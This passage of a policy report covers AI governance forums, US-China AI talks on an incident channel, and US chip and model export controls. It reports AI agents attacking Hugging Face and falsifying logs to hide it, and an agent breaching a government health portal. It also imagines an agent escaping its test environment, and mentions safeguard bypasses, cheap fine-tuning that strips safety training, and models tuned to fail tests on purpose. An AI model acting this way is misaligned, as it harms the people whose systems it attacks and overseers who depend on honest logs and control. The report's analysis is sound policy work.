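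At the first REAIM summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. Officials from the endorsing states met in March 2024 and formed working groups to compare their practices.

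The declaration came closer than the REAIM texts to rules an officer could apply, such as those navies adopted in 1972. The United States, its sponsor, had little to change because a Pentagon directive already contained similar requirements. The declaration may have given smaller allies a template for national policy, which would be a modest outcome. It could not reassure Washington about the two militaries that concern it most, because their governments had made no commitments.

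### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed adding another body to this crowded field. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. It would help countries share AI technology and coordinate their rules and standards, with special attention to developing countries. President Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. After the 2026 conference, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* still referred to Chinese "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure".

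Critics fear that the organisation would compete with the UN's Dialogue and the Western-led networks. A government that disliked one forum's safety standard could then adopt a looser one from another, and developing countries might have to choose between American and Chinese technologies. Beijing replies that the organisation would support the UN, which it still calls the main channel.

There is a risk of competition, but the Dialogue has little time or money of its own, and an organisation with a permanent staff and Chinese funding could deliver the training and computing that governments asked for in Geneva. Chesterman cites the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's argument that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from one another, but finds it too hopeful at a time when international law itself is losing authority. The organisation's purpose may matter more than the rivalry for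 controlling dangerous models, because states are unlikely to negotiate limits on AI in a body that exists to share it.

### Talk without power, or inclusion first?

Chesterman criticizes global AI governance for more than slow progress. He argues that a few private companies make the most consequential decisions, such as what to build and when to release it, and that the forums have little influence over those companies. He points to the wording of the Global Digital Compact, in which UN members committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international law but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights. Two years later, companies were better represented in Geneva but had no more binding obligations than before.

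Natorski gives states a larger role, arguing that although companies and campaigners attend, governments still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and how to carry it out. The two views are compatible, because governments can control a declaration without controlling a model. Chesterman also concedes that states keep strong powers, and cites American controls on chip exports as proof, but Washington used those powers alone and for its own ends. The forums are therefore held back less by a lack of power to restrain companies than by governments' unwillingness to use it together. The weapons talks support this reading, since states struck out the duty to check targets and no AI company had a vote.

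Chesterman observes that the more able states are to deploy autonomous weapons, the less willing they have been to accept even non-binding commitments on them. The two-state game would predict this if the strongest states expect to gain the most from acting alone. This pattern also explains why so little has changed despite 163 votes, since most of those states are promising to forgo weapons they could not have built soon.

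The opposing argument is that countries must be included in the talks before they are asked to take on obligations. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) values the panel and the Dialogue for giving shared evidence and an equal voice to countries that earlier AI talks left out. Inclusion can be defended on practical grounds as well as fairness, because a government that helped write a rule is more likely to enforce it.

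Chesterman takes this argument seriously. He points out that human rights norms grew partly because governments deliberately began with commitments that many states joined but that required little of them. That process can take decades. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it came into force in 1976. That pace may suit questions that change little over decades, such as who is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong person, but it is too slow for deciding whether to publish a model whose equivalent will be free to download within months.

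Shared vocabulary is more useful in some forums than in others. Natorski finds the same themes in texts from the UN, the OECD, NATO and the REAIM summits: AI opens a new era, its arrival is inevitable, and it brings both risks and opportunities. Governments can easily agree on such language, whether or not they plan restraint, because it rules nothing out. By contrast, the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems a future rule would cover, and delegates took eight years to reach even provisional agreement on it.

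The next two years will show how useful that work was. The experts now have a definition, a draft and a deadline in 2028, so they should move faster if confusion about terms was the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is that the best-armed states expect to gain from these weapons, the same few governments will keep objecting to the same wording.

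## What have the talks between the United States and China achieved?

Officials from the United States and China have held at least two formal sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one during trade talks in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at several summits. These talks have produced a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, and an understanding on military AI that appears in no written statement. None of these results restricts what companies in either country may build or publish.

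### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to start the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The two governments then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares their published accounts of the meeting. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, such as export controls on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules.

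The two governments sent different kinds of officials to the talks. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and approached AI as a security risk to manage. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as an area where cooperation could stabilize the whole relationship.

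The governments agreed to hold a second round but never held it. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of people. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the talks without the backing of an institution that could both test frontier models and exercise authority over them, so nobody kept the talks going when President Trump took office in January 2025. But eight months had already passed since the Geneva talks, so the change of president cannot be the whole explanation. The new administration showed little interest at first and concentrated on chips.

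At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, which covers Chinese AI policy, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks did come before the statement, but nobody has shown how they led to it.

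The Lima statement required little of either side. The United States had made a similar pledge in 2022, and there is no public sign that China had planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise is believable but changes little, because neither leader would gain from letting a computer make a decision that could destroy his own country. Its value is that each government knows the other sees the danger the same way.

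### A new dialogue

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching announcement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

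The American side confirmed the talks in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on any "when we are competing with each other".

In the two-state game, Trump described a high payoff for going ahead alone. Bessent had chosen a goal that avoids this incentive, since neither government gains when a criminal group obtains a model that can break into banks. He has come closer than most officials to making AI proliferation the subject of the talks, though he meant its spread to criminals and terrorists rather than to other states.

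Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about four months later, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the weekend to work on the incident channel.

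After Xi's visit ended on 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late that night, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. Their passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, are almost identical. The two governments' accounts differ in the details and in what officials added afterwards.

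| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Word for the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Aims that officials mentioned | Possible protocols for uncontrollable agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state actors | Jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI |

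Bessent stated the American aims, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi stated the Chinese one in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang's phrase could apply equally to a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack and to an American company that sells AI to the Pentagon.

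Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and he wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but an incident channel depends on shared definitions, and the two governments had not publicly agreed on a name for the technology.

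China's list also included a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither text specifies whether officers would use that arrangement or the AI channel after an accident involving a military AI system.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Before the presidents met again, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report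 published by AsiaOne.

China did not confirm this account in writing. According to the official news agency's version, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent said but much less specific. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported in September that Xi had already used almost the same phrase in Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

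Bessent also described it in different ways, speaking first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later saying that no major operation should begin without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any military decision but might not break one about major operations. "Involved" is just as vague, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

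Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement had no visible effect on American policy that week. At the weapons talks in Geneva, the American delegation cited the presidents' conversation but still refused a binding treaty.

Trump's own remarks seemed to conflict. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. But according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations. He also said that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said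 that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. His statements are consistent only if he meant safeguards that each country would set for itself.

It is unclear whether the separate exchange promised for November took place. VOA had expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit. Reuters' report on Bessent's interview and VOA's report of 24 November describe only what the presidents discussed and mention no meeting of AI delegations. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If they do, the only official session below the level of presidents in the two and a half years since Geneva was the one inside the trade talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

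### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is an agreed line between named offices that lets one state warn another of a dangerous AI event. Interest in such a channel grew during 2026, when AI agents broke into computer systems without being told to. VOA reports that in July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

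Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, before these incidents. The incidents showed that an AI company could break into a foreign government's system by accident. Australia, an American ally, could more or less take the company's word for what had happened. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in November that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other, in a similar case, that no deliberate attack was under way.

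Suppose an American company is testing an agent over a weekend, and the agent escapes its test environment and reaches the internet. It uses a leaked password to enter a Chinese provincial health authority's records system, copies some files, and moves on.

Someone first has to detect the intrusion. The health authority may see strange logins from a rented server in a third country but cannot tell whether an AI agent, a criminal or a spy is responsible. The American company can work out that the agent was its own, but only if it notices. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. In a case between the United States and China, investigators could spend a week like that looking for a foreign intelligence service.

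The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The American review of frontier models that began in June 2026 is voluntary and takes place before release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does require reports, but developers have up to 15 days in most cases and report to a state emergency office, not to Washington. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. In the example, the victim would therefore probably report the incident to Beijing long before the company had to report it to Washington.

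Next, American officials have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report to China. Triolo considers an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources a likely trigger, and by that standard Washington would send a message at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which might exclude copied files. In earlier talks the governments discussed incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Each government would have to judge for itself which incidents reach that level.

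A low threshold for using the line would produce many messages about minor events and reveal more about each country's companies, but it would also give officials practice. With a high threshold, they might first use the line in a crisis.

Each government would need an office to send and receive the notifications. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng have led the discussions about mutual notification, but they are economic officials. Elmgren and Koh propose that the two foreign ministries run the line with help from technical agencies. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutes could house the staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting systems that control nuclear weapons, so the offices would also need a way to reach them at any hour.

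In the example, a useful message would tell the Chinese when the agent entered, which internet addresses it used, whether it was still running and how to block it. It would also include the agent's logs, which a government would be reluctant to hand over if it had ordered the break-in.

Logs can help Chinese officials judge whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Suppose they at first think the two equally likely, but expect Washington to hand over logs after 90% of accidents and only 10% of attacks. Receiving the logs would then raise their estimate of the probability of an accident to 90%, while receiving none would lower it to 10%. Once the governments use the line routinely, Chinese officials would therefore be alarmed if Washington sent no logs.

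Silence may also mean that the company has not noticed an accident. If American companies failed to notice half of their accidents within the first few days, the probability of an accident would still be about 38% after that period of silence. Chinese officials who believed that the companies noticed everything would still put it at 10%, and could mistake an accident that engineers were slow to notice for a hostile act. The governments would therefore need to tell each other, before any incident, how well their companies can detect such accidents.

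Finally, China has to reply. Its officials could confirm that they had received the message, report whether the activity had stopped and ask for more evidence before considering retaliation. A detailed reply would show the Americans what Chinese monitoring had detected and missed. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Even a prompt acknowledgement would improve on 1999 and 2001, when Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing hotline.

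The September announcement establishes that there will be a channel, but almost nothing else. It does not define an incident, name an office, or set a deadline for a message or a reply. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. The agreement does not cover detection or domestic reporting, although the rest of the procedure depends on them.

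The procedure works best for closed models, whose developers keep records of what their agents do. If someone in a third country ran the same agent on downloaded weights, neither Washington nor Beijing would have its logs. Each could only deny responsibility, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the denial. The further open-weight models spread, the more incidents will be like this.

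### Did unofficial talks prepare the official ones?

Some evidence suggests that ideas from people around the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue reached officials. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, the Tsinghua centre that helps run the dialogue, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. Xiao instead recommended narrow steps, including technical exchanges on testing models, exercises based on imagined incidents, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later the governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents, and in November Bessent was hoping to exchange testing practices.

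The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They first met in England in 2023. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on "red lines", including that nobody should develop AI that deceives its creators or conducts cyberattacks. In Venice later that year, they recommended that experts and safety authorities establish incident reporting and contingency plans. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, and credits Pugwash with influencing the partial test ban and other treaties.

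The official steps resemble these proposals, but that is weak evidence that the proposals caused them. Hotlines have been a familiar idea since 1963, and officials had other reasons to want one. When Bessent explained the talks in May, he mentioned the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model, not the advice of scholars. The comparison with Pugwash has the same weakness, because the Cuban missile crisis and fear of fallout also pushed governments towards the test ban.

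Governments have also ignored the more demanding recommendations. The Venice group wanted an international body to ensure that states registered advanced models and set tripwires, meaning signs of danger that would trigger action. It also wanted funding for independent safety research to grow to a third of the amount spent on AI research and development. Neither the United States nor China has announced anything similar. Agents that break into a company and falsify its logs cross the scientists' red lines or come close, but no government has turned those lines into rules.

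The smaller claim that unofficial talks kept people in contact is easier to defend. Formal discussion of AI risk between the governments lapsed for two years after Geneva, while Brookings and Tsinghua kept meeting. CISS's account of a discussion among participants in such talks suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies and American participants discussed AI in Beijing on 25 August 2026, less than four weeks before the official session, in a Track 1.5 dialogue that dates from 2023. When the governments returned to the subject, they could draw on people who had spent years explaining their positions to one another.

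Participants know that unofficial talks have limits. Chan, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told an audience in October that it "matters a lot to have the official dialogue", because serious engagement on the Chinese side needs approval from the top (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026).

### What stands in the way

Asia Society thinks the most immediate obstacle may be bureaucratic. In both countries, it describes an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test frontier models are not the people with power. CAISI has most of the American government's testing expertise, but it cannot regulate, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff working on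 AI. China likewise has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models.

The gap would matter most after an incident. If the agent in the example were still copying files, Chinese officials would want their American counterparts to have it shut down. The Treasury could call the company, but no one has defined which agency could order the company to act. Turnover makes this worse in the United States, where much of the government's senior staff leaves every four years. If no permanent office runs the line, the next administration may have to start again, as happened after Geneva.

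The two governments also worry about different things. In November Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. Many Chinese experts worry more about how Washington might use safety as an argument. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing, but warns that China would not join a framework that the United States had defined alone. She also objects to treating open-source models and the movement of researchers as security threats in general. An American official may see these as channels of AI proliferation, but she may consider them ordinary scientific exchange.

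Even shared fears can be too sensitive to discuss. Both governments are concerned about AI-enabled hacking, but Asia Society says Chinese operations against American infrastructure make it hard to talk about. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse might be an easier place to start, because neither country wants others to gain such abilities. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for this danger in a top-secret setting since April 2024. They have the expertise needed for the talks, but could share little of what they find.

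The third obstacle is that the AI talks may stop when relations worsen, as the maritime talks repeatedly have. They are part of the trade consultations and so are tied to the tariff truce, which the governments agreed in September to extend by only two months past 10 November. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China protested. The head of the chip company Nvidia had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Xi and Trump still met and discussed AI. But both wanted that summit for other reasons, and a dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test.

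### How much is a minimum worth?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes that September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. James Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, does not consider arms control a suitable model at this stage because the two countries perceive the risks too differently and there is too little data to negotiate with. He thinks standards and guidelines would be more realistic.

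People who value the talks more highly do not expect much more from them. In an AFP report that The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen meeting, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He proposes "selective sharing", in which officials would start with limited information about incidents, including cases that are already public, and put off deciding what each side must disclose. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

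The two camps therefore disagree more about the value of what the talks can achieve than about what is possible. The supporters have the better case on accidents. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway agent for an attack, so each has a reason to tell the truth and to listen, as the American and Soviet navies did. A channel for discussing accidents requires no trust in the other side's wider intentions, and avoiding a single crisis would justify many meetings. The sceptics have the better case on restraint, because nothing in the talks so far lowers what either country expects to gain from building or publishing a more capable model. Trump's remarks in May suggest that he would resist any attempt to lower those gains.

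Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested in October that turning the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue" would be a meaningful result. He and Chan also hoped for a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and Chan thought both goals were feasible for November. Public accounts of Shenzhen do not show that the governments reached either goal. They could find out with little effort how much work remains by running one of the exercises that Xiao recommended. If an American official sent a practice message about an imaginary AI agent in a Chinese hospital, both sides would learn within a day whether anyone answers and whether that person can find someone to switch the agent off.

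## Can talks slow the spread of AI itself?

A government that fears dangerous AI can try to limit who gets it, or it can assume AI will spread and try to limit the harm. Incident channels, shared safety research and common safeguards mainly limit harm, and they would be useful even if every state had a powerful model. Limiting who gets AI is harder to do through talks, because chipmakers, cloud companies and developers control the technology other states want, and a dialogue affects them only if a government turns its conclusions into rules. So far, governments have mostly written such rules alone.

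### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, wanted to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. In October 2023 BIS added less powerful chips to the controls and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing goods to China through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and more chipmaking tools, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

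In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its broadest measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept easy access to chips, arms-embargoed countries got almost none, and all other countries faced a cap on imported computing power. The framework also placed model weights under export control for the first time, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Allies in the middle tier objected. In May 2025, before the framework's main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it.

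In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began judging each application separately. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a limit on volume.

Five months later, on 12 June, BIS told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, even one working in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models, which were already in use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the safeguards and exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June BIS exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign customers regained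 access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The letter treated use over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The latest rule, of 16 November 2026, covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing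 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. On this rough estimate, 750 chips would need about five months to match the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, and about two years to match GPT-4's. At this threshold, the rule therefore targets the largest training runs and allows many smaller ones.

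It also removed the Biden-era control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. American rules now list the chips but have no general licence requirement for advanced weights. However, the June letter shows that BIS can still restrict one company's models at short notice.

Washington could impose and reverse its rules quickly because it didn't need other governments to agree. The control on weights never took effect, the order on Fable lasted 19 days, and the policy on the H200 changed after three years. Other governments cannot plan around rules like these, and the five countries named in November had no say in the terms they are supposed to help enforce. An agreement could offer steadier rules and partners willing to enforce them.

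### What gets past the controls

Smugglers have moved significant numbers of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used falsified papers to ship at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 for an H100, that is some 5,000 chips, several times the November threshold. This figure covers only one network that investigators caught, so it gives only a minimum for the total. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

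Chinese companies had less need to smuggle AI chips while they could rent computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

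BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited such arrangements. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

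The evidence on Chinese substitutes is poor. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was defending American policy, said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Low orders could mean that Chinese chips are good enough, that the American conditions are too expensive, or that Beijing wants its companies to buy at home. BIS took the substitutes seriously enough to warn in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

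Gomes cites DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that export controls are not enough to prevent capable models from appearing. He is right, and Chinese open-weight models still trail the frontier by only months. But nobody knows how close they would be if their developers could buy any chip they wanted. The controls have probably made Chinese training slower and more expensive without long delaying anyone's access to strong models.

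### What talks could add

| Channel | What talks could add | Who would have to agree | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A common control list, and a promise not to take sales another state has refused | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Sales; for Washington, the freedom to change the list alone |
| Rented computing | Common customer checks and a shared register of large rentals | The chip suppliers and hosts such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil | Income from Chinese customers, and some commercial secrecy |
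| Published weights | Agreed tests and a danger threshold before release | China and the United States first, then other states with strong open-weight developers | Their companies' freedom to publish |
| Theft | Minimum security standards | States that host frontier developers or copies of their weights | Money and speed; for rivals, a target for spying |
| Distillation | Shared warnings about customers who question models in bulk | States whose companies sell or resell access | Customers' privacy; for followers, a cheap way to catch up |
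| Research and people | Secrecy for a few dangerous methods | Every state with leading researchers | Open science and free movement |

Talks about chips would work best without China. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Five friendly governments could therefore agree on a list of goods to control, as the nuclear supplier groups did. The Wassenaar Arrangement already coordinates controls on dual-use goods, but it is poorly suited to this because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. A new group would also have to settle who bears the cost. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose Chinese orders, and they would want Washington to stop licensing its own companies to make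 sales it asks them to refuse.

Controlling rented computing involves many more states. The November rule counts together what a Chinese company rents at one data centre or at several linked ones. A company that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites for separate projects might never reach the threshold, and no single operator would see the pattern. A shared register of rentals could reveal it. Malaysia's trade minister took a step in this direction in November by saying that data centres would have to disclose chip imports and power use. Host governments have little reason to go further if Washington can penalise them anyway, but they might agree to in return for a secure supply of chips for their own use.

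For models with published weights, agreement between Washington and Beijing matters most, because Chinese companies build most of the popular models of this kind. Governments can already test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published their assessment on 23 July. They could not delay publication of the weights, but an agreement could use the same interval between opening a model to users and publishing its weights.

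The results also show that the choice of threshold could determine whether a rule stops a given model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network once in ten attempts. A rule that delayed models able to write complete exploits would have let it through, whereas a rule against models that can carry out a full attack would have stopped it. A technical committee could explain what each test measures, but governments would have to choose between the rules, knowing whose companies each would affect.

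Testers would also have to remove the model's safeguards first, because testing only whether it refuses dangerous requests would measure something any user can undo. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safety training. Each side would also worry that its rival might tune a model to fail the tests on purpose or keep a stronger one unpublished. Keeping a model unpublished would defeat an agreement on capabilities, but not one on release.

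Theft of model weights is a different problem, because every developer already wants to prevent it. The American research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, and in 2024 no AI company met the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, according to Belfield. Allies could agree on a minimum level for anyone who stores frontier weights, so that a developer's data centre abroad is no less secure than the one at home. Rivals can offer each other much less, because discussing defences in detail would help spies and nobody can verify a promise not to steal.

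Talks can do little to control the spread of methods or the movement of skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s and restricted its export, but had largely dismantled the controls by 2000 because researchers and open-source programmers had spread the knowledge anyway. Skilled people also move for their own reasons. According to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, a decline that required no international agreement.

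### The case for letting AI spread

Releasing AI models openly helps the states whose companies do it. American controls keep Chinese companies short of computing power, but a company can still win users abroad by giving its model away, and foreign governments that rely on the model have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. The June order made Chinese open models more attractive. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski say that some states already treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure.

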